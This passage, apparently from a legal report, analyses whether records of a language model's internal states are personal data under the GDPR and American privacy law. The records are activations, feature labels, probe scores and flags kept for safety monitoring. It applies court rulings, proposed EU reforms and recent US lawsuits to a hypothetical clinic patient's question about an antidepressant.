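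To be personal data, the recovered text must also point to somebody. A university that recovered "Can I stop taking sertraline now that I feel better?" from an unlabelled file would not know who wrote it, because millions of people could have. It would know if the message opened with the patient's full name and date of birth. Such details were also among the easiest to recover in the GPT-2 experiments.

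A company that wants to share activations as anonymous data would therefore have to check the prompts that produced them for identifying details, as well as deleting the account column.

### Labels about the model

Suppose a feature labelled "considering deception" is active while the model answers the patient. The label concerns the model, which has no data protection rights. The argument from *YS* that a record is not personal data is strongest for a label like this, because it resembles a note about how an official reached a decision.

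The row as a whole still contains the account number and the time, so it shows that something unusual may have happened in this patient's conversation. Whether the label itself relates to the patient probably depends on its purpose and effect. If the clinic uses it to decide whether to review the conversation, restrict the account or warn the patient that the advice was unreliable, the label affects the patient's interests and *Nowak* fits well. If researchers use it only to improve the model, without going back to individual conversations, the argument from *YS* is stronger.

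If a "deception" feature is active only because the patient described lying to a relative, the record's content comes from the patient's life, even if an engineer classified it as model behaviour. An organisation that treats every label about the model as impersonal would miss such cases.

A label such as "user is distressed" or "older adult" is much easier to classify as personal data, because it describes the user and the clinic can identify the user from the account number. A mistaken label is still personal data, just as an examiner's mistaken comment is.

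### Labels about somebody else

A patient might write, "My husband Piotr has started drinking again." The feature record could then contain "alcohol dependence" at the token "Piotr". *Nowak* established that the same information can relate to several people and be personal data for each of them, provided each is identifiable. The examiner's comments in that case were information about the examiner as well as the candidate.

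The clinic can probably identify Piotr, because he is the husband of a patient whose name it knows. He would then have rights over a record created by a service he has never used. The name "Piotr" alone would not identify him to a provider that could not find out who the patient was. A full name and an employer might identify him, and a prompt about a public figure would certainly identify that person. The same label can therefore be personal data in the clinic's copy of the log but not in the provider's.

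### Logs without account numbers, and counts

Removing the account number from a log does not necessarily make it anonymous. The clinic's website may have recorded who was logged in at 09:14 on 3 November 2026, so the time alone could identify the patient. Deleting the register would not necessarily make the log anonymous either. Stalla-Bourdillon quotes guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which national regulators cooperate, under which data become anonymous only when the conditions for anonymity are met. Erasing the identifying information kept by the organisation is therefore not enough if other sources could still reveal the person.

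The outcome also depends on the kind of record. A flag stripped of its account number, conversation number and time shows only "yes" for "user distress", and probably could not be traced to a person. The same is true of an isolated probe score. A feature record for a long conversation could still connect "nurse", "lighthouse", "twins" and "sertraline", which might be enough to identify someone in a small town. Raw activations may contain the patient's name in recoverable form even if the provider deletes every identifying column.

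Counts are usually not personal data. A report that 212 of 9,400 conversations in a month set off the distress flag describes the service and does not allow anyone to identify a patient. In *Nowak*, the CJEU drew a similar contrast between an exam, which evaluates one person, and a representative survey. But a count can be personal data if the group is very small. If the clinic had only one patient online on a particular morning, "1 of 1" would be personal data for anyone who knew who that patient was.

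The organisation still processes personal data while it produces the count, because it has to read the individual rows. Processing includes nearly anything an organisation does with personal data, even deleting them. A probe that scores a patient's message therefore processes personal data even if it does not store the result.

### When a label becomes special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to personal data about health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and to genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Three CJEU rulings suggest that a label inferred from an activation can fall under this article even if the user never stated the fact.

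*OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned the director of a Lithuanian organisation that received public money. National law required the director to declare private interests, and a public ethics commission published such declarations online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner. Article 9 does not list names, but readers could deduce the director's sexual orientation from the partner's name. The court held that publishing data liable to reveal sexual orientation indirectly is processing of special category data.

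In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that the protection applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

The feature label "antidepressant medication" beside account 40718 looks very similar to such an order, and it is probably health data. The generated description probably is too, including the part that may be invented. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion more generally, that an inference drawn from an AI model can be special category data if it indirectly reveals someone's health, even if nobody has reproduced a medical record.

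Context matters more for the distress score. A score of 0.62 beside a clinic patient's question about an antidepressant probably reveals something about the patient's mental health. In a shop's chatbot, the same score may mean only that a customer is angry about a late parcel. Article 9 does not list age, gender, education or socioeconomic status as special categories. But a probe for ethnicity or religion would produce special category data about any identifiable user, and could do so even if the user had mentioned neither.

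It is unclear how far this reaches into raw activations. The patient's activations contain the word "sertraline" in recoverable form, so they are probably health data already. But someone might also use a future probe to infer a user's religion from the activations of a conversation about cooking. A broad reading of *OT* would bring those activations under Article 9 because they are liable to reveal religion. On that reading, the article could cover almost any detailed record of what people write. Under a narrower reading, the answer would depend on whether somebody is reasonably likely to draw the inference, so the organisation's actual probes and plans would matter. The CJEU has not chosen between these readings for data of this kind.

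### The dispute over model weights

Lawyers have argued for years about the related question of whether a model's weights are personal data about the people described in its training data. Veale, Binns and Edwards suggested in 2018 that some models might be, because attackers can sometimes extract facts about those people. They compared such a model to pseudonymised data. Denmark's data protection authority took the opposite position on large language models in 2023, and Hamburg's did the same in 2024. Both argued that training turns the text into abstract mathematical representations and probabilities, so the model does not contain personal data.

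The EDPB concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case, considering how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it by asking questions. Nolte and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper, arguing that a model from which personal data can be extracted is itself personal data. They cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word, and compare training to compressing a file, which reduces the data but preserves essential details.

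A session log is an easier case than a model's weights, whichever side is right about the weights. An enormous number of documents jointly shape the weights, and no particular weight belongs to a particular person. KC and colleagues observe that a model need not hold a personal detail as a separate record that someone could inspect or delete. Each row of the clinic's log is such a record. It comes from one conversation, and the account number shows whose conversation it was.

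The evidence about recovering data also differs. The dispute over weights is about whether the model has memorised a particular person's data and whether an attacker can extract them. Experiments have already shown that a search can recover short prompts from a complete layer of activations, and anyone can read feature labels and descriptions directly.

A provider might still argue, as Hamburg does about weights, that raw activations are abstract mathematics. The argument is weaker for the clinic's log, because the activations represent one patient's question and somebody chose to keep them. The CJEU has also accepted that data it considers impersonal in themselves, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, can be personal data when a holder has the means to link them to someone. A court could therefore agree with Hamburg about weights and still find that the clinic's activation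 log is personal data.

### The proposal to change the definition

The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its wording for Article 4(1) would have made clear that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation can. Information also would not have become personal data for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

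The proposed change would have helped the clinic's provider but not the clinic, which holds the register and can identify every patient. A provider with account numbers but no register could have argued that its log fell outside the GDPR, even if it sent scores to the clinic. It can already make part of that argument under *EDPS v SRB*, but the change would have removed much of the risk that the clinic's ability to identify patients makes the log personal data for the provider too.

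Member states had opposed the proposal's new definition of personal data since February 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also objected in a joint opinion, and Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council, which represents national governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

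The European Parliament had not agreed its position when White wrote on 22 October, and a search of November's news found no vote. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Negotiations with the Council and Commission can start only after Parliament settles its position, so the Commission's wording could in theory return.

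The pseudonymisation amendment may matter more in practice for internal-state records. *EDPS v SRB* left open what an organisation must do to show that a recipient cannot identify anyone. Stalla-Bourdillon thinks regulators need to fill this gap and recommends the British privacy regulator's test of whether a motivated intruder could identify someone. The EDPB's pseudonymisation guidelines, which she considers compatible with the judgment, let an organisation define the group of recipients from whom it must conceal identities. For activation logs, a useful standard would also have to cover who has the model's weights, because an outsider who obtains the weights may be able to recover a patient's name from a log even if no names are written in it.

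## What must the holder do if they are personal data?

An organisation that controls a log of personal data needs a lawful ground for keeping it and must answer requests from the people the log describes. Under the GDPR, the patient in the sertraline example could ask for a copy of the rows and, in some circumstances, demand that the organisation correct or delete them. The organisation normally has one month to respond and cannot charge for the first copy.

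These rights are settled law, but their application to internal-state records is an inference. *Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024), an article on inferred data and profiles, notes that for many of these rights, it is unclear how they should work in practice.

### Who has to answer the patient

Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Whether an organisation is the controller depends more on what it actually decides than on what a contract calls it.

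If the clinic decides to watch for distress and the provider runs the probe on the clinic's instructions, the clinic is the controller and the provider is its processor. The patient sends data requests to the clinic, and the provider has to help the clinic reply. If the provider also scans the same messages for cyberattacks under its own usage policy, it is probably the controller of those scores. Under Article 28(10), a processor also becomes a controller if it starts choosing its own purposes for the data, such as using the patient's activations to train a probe for other customers.

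If the clinic and the provider choose the monitoring together, they are joint controllers, and the patient can make a request to either. In a 2018 case about a Facebook fan page, the CJEU held that a joint controller need not have access to the data. The clinic could therefore share responsibility for scores that only the provider can see.

### Getting a copy

Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-487/21* (2023) concerned a man who asked CRIF, an Austrian credit reporting agency, for emails and database extracts containing his data, but received only a summary. The court held that a copy must reproduce all the data faithfully and intelligibly. The company may have to provide database extracts if the person needs them to exercise other rights. When a company has generated data from other data, the context is essential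 to making the copy intelligible.

Probe scores and generated descriptions are data of this kind. The clinic would not supply a copy by replying only that it held "monitoring data". The number 0.62 alone would be faithful but not intelligible. An adequate reply would probably name the distress probe and its version, explain the scale and the threshold of 0.60, and show the message that produced the score. It would also include the sentence about not telling the doctor, with a warning that some details may be invented.

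Raw activations are harder to present. *ICO consultation on Right of Access Guidance*, the British campaign group Open Rights Group's response to its national regulator, argues that access rights should cover even data embeddings, which represent a person as hundreds of abstract numbers. The CJEU's phrase "all those data" also suggests broad access. The clinic could send the activations with an explanation and the original message, but it is unclear whether a court would accept the explanation and message alone. The activations would mean nothing to most patients, but an expert who also had the probe's weights could check the score.

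A provider might object that scores reveal how its probe works. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It also held that Austrian law could not, as a general rule, exclude access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. A provider might also argue that attackers could use their scores to practise evading the probe. Thousands of scores for carefully varied messages could help an attacker a lot, although one score would help very little. The CJEU has not ruled on this argument, which would presumably need similar balancing.

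Article 14 requires the clinic to tell people what kinds of data it holds about them, even if no one has made a request. The judgment confirms that Article 14 covers data a controller generates itself. A general notice that the clinic stores chats would probably not cover distress scores.

### Whether a score can be inaccurate

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. It is easiest to apply to the generated description. If the patient always meant to consult the doctor, the description is a false statement about the patient, and the clinic should correct or delete it.

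Accuracy is harder to judge for the score of 0.62. In *Nowak*, the CJEU held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate cannot correct wrong exam answers afterwards, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. But the data would be inaccurate if scripts were mixed up or a comment misrecorded the examiner's assessment. By analogy, the log is accurate if probe version 3 produced 0.62 for this patient's message. But if a nurse copies "patient is distressed" into the medical file, the entry is a claim about the patient, and the patient can dispute it.

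A score may also be presented as a probability. Suppose that 62 of every 100 messages scoring 0.62 come from distressed users. A calm patient among the other 38 has not received a wrong score, just as a dry day does not disprove a 62% forecast of rain. If only 30 come from distressed users, the score exaggerates the risk for the whole group, and the patient has a much stronger case that it is inaccurate. Many probes output numbers between 0 and 1 that are not true probabilities. The CJEU has not decided whether a badly calibrated score is inaccurate under Article 16.

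The patient also has weaker remedies. Article 16 lets the patient complete the record with a statement, such as "I had already booked an appointment to discuss this." Article 18 lets the patient stop the clinic from using a disputed score for most purposes while the clinic checks it.

### Deleting the chat but keeping the activations

Under Article 17, the patient can demand erasure if, for example, the clinic no longer needs the data or never had a lawful ground for processing them. If the clinic has to erase the conversation but deletes only the text and keeps a full layer of activations beside account 40718, it probably has not complied, because someone with the model could recover the patient's words from the activations. Nolte and colleagues argue that the right to erasure extends even to personal data embedded in a model's weights, which are much harder to delete than rows in a log.

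Deleting the activations and keeping the text would achieve little either, as long as someone still has the model and can recompute them.

A flag can serve a different purpose from the conversation, so the clinic would have to justify keeping each kind of record separately. It may need the flag to show why a nurse telephoned the patient, even when nobody needs the exact words any more. If the clinic erases rows, Article 19 generally requires it to tell anyone it has sent them to, including the provider.

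The right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, and it can conflict with a court's order to preserve evidence. A patient considering a lawsuit may prefer to request restriction under Article 18, which can require the clinic to keep rows it would otherwise delete.

### Lawful grounds for monitoring

Article 6 lists six lawful grounds for processing personal data. Consent suits safety monitoring badly, because anyone planning misuse could refuse it. A private provider is more likely to rely on legitimate interests, which involve a three-part test:

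1. The provider, or someone else, must have a legitimate interest. The GDPR's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples.
2. The monitoring must be necessary, so the provider cannot choose an intrusive method if a milder one would work as well.
3. The user's interests and rights must not override that interest. The sensitivity of the data matters here, and so does whether users would expect the monitoring.

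A cyberattack probe that scores every message but stores only the flags would have a good chance of passing the legitimate interests test. A probe that estimates every user's age and keeps the results in case they prove useful would probably fail the second part of the test, which requires the processing to be necessary. Users can object to monitoring based on legitimate interests, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a public hospital would need another legal ground for those tasks.

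The Council of the EU wants the GDPR to state expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The Council's proposed Article 88 bis would keep the balancing test and the right to object, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. Monitoring a model in use would presumably count as operating it. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position on the proposal in February 2027.

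### When a label reveals health

Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of them. The clinic could probably use the exception for health care if it computes distress scores to look after patients and its staff are bound by professional secrecy. A provider that scores distress for its own purposes would usually need the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that allows it.

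If a patient's message mentions the antidepressant sertraline, a probe that looks only for cyberattacks still runs on activations that contain that information. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that Article 9 covers a whole set of data if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them. A raw activation record fits this description closely. A cyberattack score of 0.02 reveals nothing about the patient's health, so the provider could justify keeping the score much more easily. The provider would still need an exception to process the message itself, even if it did no monitoring.

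Recent reforms offer little help. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* records an amendment to the EU's AI Act that has been in force since 27 July 2026, but distress monitoring is not bias detection. The Council's proposal contains a narrow exception for sensitive data that end up in training data incidentally, as KIberblick explains. Companies would have to delete such data on finding them, or at least keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception would not cover a company that builds a probe to look for distress, because that company collects health data deliberately.

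### Blocking an account after a flag

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU applied it to a German credit agency that sold scores to banks. The agency disputed that its score was a decision, since the bank made the final choice. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. The CJEU held that producing such a score was itself a decision.

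If the clinic's software blocks account 40718 whenever the provider sends a distress flag, the flag itself could count as a decision for the same reason. If it didn't, the patient might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the provider would deny making the decision and the clinic would not know how the probe worked. The CJEU wanted to prevent this kind of gap in protection.

Article 22 applies only if the block has a significant effect and the decision is solely automated. Losing the only convenient way to renew a prescription is a far more serious effect than having an older model answer one question. In the dissertation *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan reads "solely automated" as meaning that no human is meaningfully involved. A nurse who examines the conversation and can overrule the flag would probably count as meaningful human involvement,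 but a second language model that reviews the probe's output would not.

When Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision even if nobody complains. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, Article 22(4) requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The health care exception may therefore allow the clinic to compute a distress score but not to block the patient automatically because of it.

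The patient would also be entitled to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The CJEU held that she could obtain the profile the agency had actually used and an explanation of how it had reached the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the agency might satisfy the rule by showing how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

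For the patient, such an explanation might read, "Without the words 'stop taking', your message would have scored 0.41, below our threshold of 0.60." The provider could produce this by running the message without those words through the same model and probe, if it still has the versions it used.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Data minimisation, in Article 5, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. Under storage limitation, an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. How much data it may keep, and for how long, depends on the purpose because neither principle sets a maximum file size or number of days. The table gives plausible applications of these principles, all of which are inferences.

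| Purpose | What the holder could justify | What would be hard to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting staff to a distressed patient | A score and flag linked to the message, until staff have dealt with the alert | A full layer of activations |
| Investigating a suspected attack | The text and activations of the flagged session, until the investigation ends | Activations from every customer |
| Testing a new probe | A sample of activations without account numbers, until the test ends | All activations, in case a future probe needs them |

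The principles usually favour keeping a score over a raw activation, but a very small record can be inadequate. If the clinic kept only the word "yes", it could not check whether the flag was right or explain it to the patient. A safety team may also need activations to learn why a probe missed an attack. The GDPR can allow this if the team states the purpose in advance and limits what it keeps. It also allows longer storage for scientific research, with safeguards.

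Anthropic keeps classification scores longer than flagged text. A company might want old scores to recognise repeated misuse, but once it has deleted the text, neither the company nor the user can easily check whether a score was fair. A company can keep counts indefinitely if they cannot identify anyone.

### If the provider cannot identify the patient

Article 11 covers controllers whose purposes do not require them to identify people. A provider that controls its own cyberattack scores but has no clinic register need not acquire one just to answer the patient's request. If it can show that it cannot identify the patient, the rights to access, correction and erasure do not apply.

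They apply again if the patient supplies enough information. The account number might be enough, along with some proof that the account belongs to the patient. If the provider has deleted the account numbers, the patient could send the exact question and the time it was asked, and the provider could look for matching activations. A match would show that the log contains that question but not that this patient wrote it.

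Article 11 does not make the log anonymous, so the provider still needs a lawful ground and must still protect the data. The right to object and the restrictions on automated decisions also still apply. Under the Council's proposed Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person. KIberblick reports that processors would still be subject to the GDPR, so a provider that runs the distress probe on the clinic's behalf could not use this provision to avoid its duties.

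## How do American privacy laws treat them?

The United States has no general federal privacy statute comparable to the GDPR. Congress has passed separate laws for health care, banking and young children's data, and some states have added broader laws. The rights of the patient in the sertraline example therefore depend on where the patient lives and who runs the assistant. The text of these statutes is settled, but how they apply to the log is an inference.

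In the first hypothetical case, the patient lives in California and asks the question in the provider's own app, under account number 40718, with no clinic involved.

### California's definition of personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has applied since 2020 to for-profit companies above a certain size. It defines personal information as anything that "identifies, relates to, describes, is reasonably capable of being associated with" a particular person or household. The Act's examples include account numbers, health information and inferences that a company draws "to create a profile about a consumer". Such a profile might reflect the person's psychological trends, attitudes or behaviour.

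The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concludes that people can generally demand to see inferences that a company itself generates about them. The CCPA gives access to information that a company has collected "about" a person, which is broader than information collected from that person. The opinion does not bind courts, though California judges usually give such opinions weight.

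An inference has to meet two conditions. First, the company must have drawn it from one of the many kinds of information the Act lists, and a message linked to an account number easily qualifies. Second, the company must use the inference to create a profile, which means predicting some important characteristic of the person. The opinion gives the example of a company that infers a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it, without creating a profile. European law does not require the company to use the inference to create a profile.

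The table applies the profile condition to each kind of record.

| Record | A use that probably creates a profile | A use that probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation record | Running new probes on it to estimate the user's age or mood | Studying why the model made a mistake |
| Feature record | Using "antidepressant medication" to decide what to show the user next | Counting how often each topic comes up |
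| Probe score | Keeping distress scores to predict what the user will do | Choosing which model answers one request, then deleting the score |
| Generated description | Judging whether the user will stop treatment | Checking why the model gave bad advice |
| Flag | Treating the account as high-risk in future | Testing how often the probe gives false alarms |

A provider that stores a history of flags so that it can restrict an account sooner next time is predicting the user's behaviour. The opinion's test is not limited to advertising, so it would be hard for the provider to argue that this history is not a profile just because its purpose is to stop attacks rather than sell anything.

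The user could also argue that the score need not meet the profile condition. The Act's list of examples is expressly incomplete, so a score stored beside account 40718 might count as personal information simply because it "relates to" the user. But the opinion applies both conditions to inferences, and it is unclear which reading a court would adopt for a safety score.

If the user is entitled to the score, the provider cannot withhold it just by calling it proprietary. In the California Attorney General's view, the CCPA does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, but a company that withholds an inference on that ground must prove that the inference is a trade secret. Because a method can be secret even if its result for one person is not, the provider would probably have to disclose the score of 0.62 but not the probe's weights.

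The right to deletion is narrower than the right of access because it covers only information the company collected *from* the person. A user might therefore be able to obtain a distress score but not have it deleted. The user could not sue over a refusal, since the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. The attorney general and a state privacy agency enforce the rest of the law.

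### Activations as an "abstract digital format"

AB 1008, a 2024 amendment, is more directly relevant to raw activations. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The amendment says that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* lists the amendment's examples: compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems "that are capable of outputting personal information".

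A log of activations resembles an encrypted file and is not itself an AI system. The model's weights act as the key, because anyone who has them can search for the words that produced the numbers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, similarly likened text-generating AI to data compression, according to Mondaq's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations For AI Models*.

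An earlier version of California's AB 1008 named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The final text refers to what a system can output. This suggests that whether someone can get the information out matters more than which part of the system holds it. But Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) noted that the proposals did not specify which components might contain personal data.

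On this reading, a full layer of activations is the user's own message in another format. The user could then demand its deletion as well as a copy, because the message came from the user. The argument is weaker for a feature record or a log of only last-token activations, because it is less clear that anyone could recover the message from either.

AB 1008 concerns only the format of information. The CCPA still does not cover a file that nobody can reasonably link to a person, and it exempts deidentified information and aggregate counts.

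### Why neural data laws do not apply

California's governor signed SB 1223 on the same day as AB 1008, adding consumers' neural data to the CCPA's list of sensitive personal information (*California Privacy AI Legislation Tracker*). The term covers measurements of a person's central or peripheral nervous system, such as brain waves recorded by a headset, not activations from an artificial neural network. Colorado's neural data law, also from 2024, likewise concerns the human nervous system.

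California's definition also excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The distress score describes the user's state of mind, but it is not neural data because the probe derived it from typed words. If a patient wrote the question using a brain implant, the implant's signals would be neural data, but the activations the model computed from the resulting text probably would not be.

The distress score may still be sensitive personal information because it concerns the user's health. People can ask a company to limit its use of such information if the company uses it to infer characteristics about them. A distress probe is meant to do this, but a cyberattack probe that happens to run on a message about sertraline does not use the health information that way.

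### Health privacy laws and the clinic

The clinic's own log mostly falls outside the CCPA, which exempts medical information that other privacy laws protect. The main federal law of this kind is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It covers insurers, most health care providers, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them. An AI provider that processes patients' messages for the clinic would normally be a business associate and would need a contract that limits what it may do with the messages.

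HIPAA protects identifiable information about a patient's health, care or payments, in any form. All five rows of the clinic's log probably qualify. The provider's lack of a patient register helps it less under HIPAA than under European law. The simplest way to take data outside HIPAA is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including account numbers and dates more exact than the year. Deleting those columns is not enough if the clinic knows that someone could still identify the patient, for instance by recovering a name from raw activations.

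Patients have a right to see records that the clinic uses to make decisions about them. If a nurse calls a patient because of the distress flag, the patient can probably demand to see the flag and the score. The right probably does not cover activations that engineers use only to test the software. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so enforcement depends mainly on the federal health department and state attorneys general.

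HIPAA would not cover the same question typed into an ordinary chatbot app, because the company behind the app is not acting for a clinic. Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act partly to fill this gap, and most of it took effect in March 2024. The Act protects information that can be linked to a person and that identifies the person's physical or mental health. It expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data using algorithms or machine learning. Its wording fits feature records, distress scores and generated descriptions better than that of any other American statute considered here.

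The provider needs consent to collect a Washington user's health data beyond what the requested service requires. Answering the question requires processing the word "sertraline", but not keeping a distress score for research. The Act's exception for preventing security incidents and illegal activity should cover much of what a cyberattack probe does, but would be hard to apply to a distress probe. Users can sue under Washington's consumer protection law.

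*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes two lawsuits by California patients, *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare* and *Stewart v. Kurien*. The patients allege that AI tools recorded their appointments without consent and then generated notes falsely stating that they had agreed. Their claims rely partly on California's medical confidentiality law. Both cases were at the complaint stage in May 2026. The alleged false notes resemble the sentence in the clinic's log about not telling the doctor.

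### Lawsuits over people reading chats

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) describes how OpenAI pays outside workers to review users' chats. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the programme, called Project Lily, uses anonymised conversations to evaluate models, but that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive details may remain visible.

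Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action the same month, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent. A search of news from October onwards found no ruling.

The central complaint would not fit a probe that OpenAI ran on its own computers, because the probe would not show anyone's words to a stranger. The claim about misleading users might still apply. If a company stored distress scores while assuring users that nobody analysed their moods, those users could make a similar argument without pointing to any human reader. The central complaint would fit better if the company sent flagged conversations, with their scores and descriptions, to outside reviewers.

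Regulators have brought related claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over its statements about safety. The states also object to the collection of children's data without proper consent, and Montana's suit includes claims under state privacy law. A proposed class action over children's data had reached a federal court in California on 13 October. All nine cases were newly filed when Bernard and Hendrix wrote on 18 October.

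The states accuse OpenAI of doing too little to find out which users are children. A probe that estimates age could help a company answer that charge, but a stored score suggesting that a user was 11 might help show that the company had reason to know that user was a child.

### Whether a probe can eavesdrop

Users may also be able to sue under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 wiretapping law. Section 631 prohibits third parties from reading or trying to learn the contents of a communication in transit without consent (WSGR Data Advisor, *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*, 2025). A successful plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation, so a class action can become very expensive. California generally requires consent from everyone in the conversation. The federal Wiretap Act usually requires it from only one party, so the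 clinic's consent could often be enough to cover the provider.

Under section 631, a party to a conversation cannot be liable for eavesdropping on it. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2023) found that courts had relied on this rule most often when dismissing section 631 claims over website chat windows. A provider that runs a probe in its own app therefore has a strong defence, because the user's conversation is with the provider.

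The defence is weaker in the clinic, where the patient may believe that only the clinic receives the message. Courts disagree about whether a supplier becomes a third party only if it uses conversations for its own purposes, or whether being capable of doing so is enough. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a federal court in California applied the capability test in November 2025 and let a class action continue. Invoca's software analysed customers' telephone calls to other companies, including the callers' sentiment. Farley and Saladrigas report that the court found the allegations of undisclosed AI analysis sufficient for an eavesdropping claim.

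Automated analysis can therefore support a claim, at least at this early stage, even if no person listens. Invoca's software analysed what callers said, whereas a probe reads activations computed from a message. This difference probably would not help the provider, because a distress score still reveals something about the message's meaning.

A later case suggests that the provider's plans for the data matter too. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss wiretapping claims against Otter.ai, which transcribes online meetings. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the claim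 of unauthorised computer access but let the claims over interception, eavesdropping and voice data proceed. A provider that trained new probes on the clinic's conversations would be in a similar position to Otter.

Federal law has been more favourable to suppliers. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a court in Illinois dismissed a Wiretap Act claim in January 2026 over an AI telephone service used by dental clinics. The court held that analysing calls was part of the service, and so fell within the ordinary course of the supplier's business, and that refining the AI with call data was at least incidental to the service, according to Inside Class Actions. *When AI Answers the Phone* (JD Supra, 2026) reports that the plaintiff's amended complaint, filed in February, describes the AI tools as a separate, optional product. A patient could argue that a distress probe is also separate and optional,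 since the assistant can answer questions without one. The provider would reply that safety monitoring is part of offering the assistant at all.

Timing could also decide a section 631 claim. MLex's *US judge rules in favor of Google on CIPA claims* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a California federal judge ruled for Google in a web-tracking case because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Google read their communications in transit. A probe that scores a message while the model is answering looks more like interception than one that engineers run on saved activations a week later. No court appears to have decided when a message to a clinic's AI assistant stops being in transit.

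Even a plaintiff with a good legal argument has to show a real injury to sue in federal court. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI by default in their email, chat and video meetings. A California federal court dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. The lawyer Wen explains that the plaintiffs described what Gemini could read but did not identify any of their own data that it had read. The judge gave them 21 days to refile, according to Citizen Digital's *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*.

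A stored score could supply the fact that was missing in *Thele*. The row for account 40718 at 09:14 shows that a probe processed this patient's message. If the provider had computed the score and discarded it, the patient might be unable to prove that the processing happened. The patient would still have to show that the processing caused concrete harm.

Companies also argue that users agreed to the processing. In *Couture v. OpenAI*, filed in May 2026, a ChatGPT user alleges that tracking code sent her queries to Meta and Google. In August OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that she had accepted its terms and privacy policy (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). A search found no ruling. A similar suit against the AI search company Perplexity ended when the plaintiff dropped it (Futurism, *Privacy Who?*).

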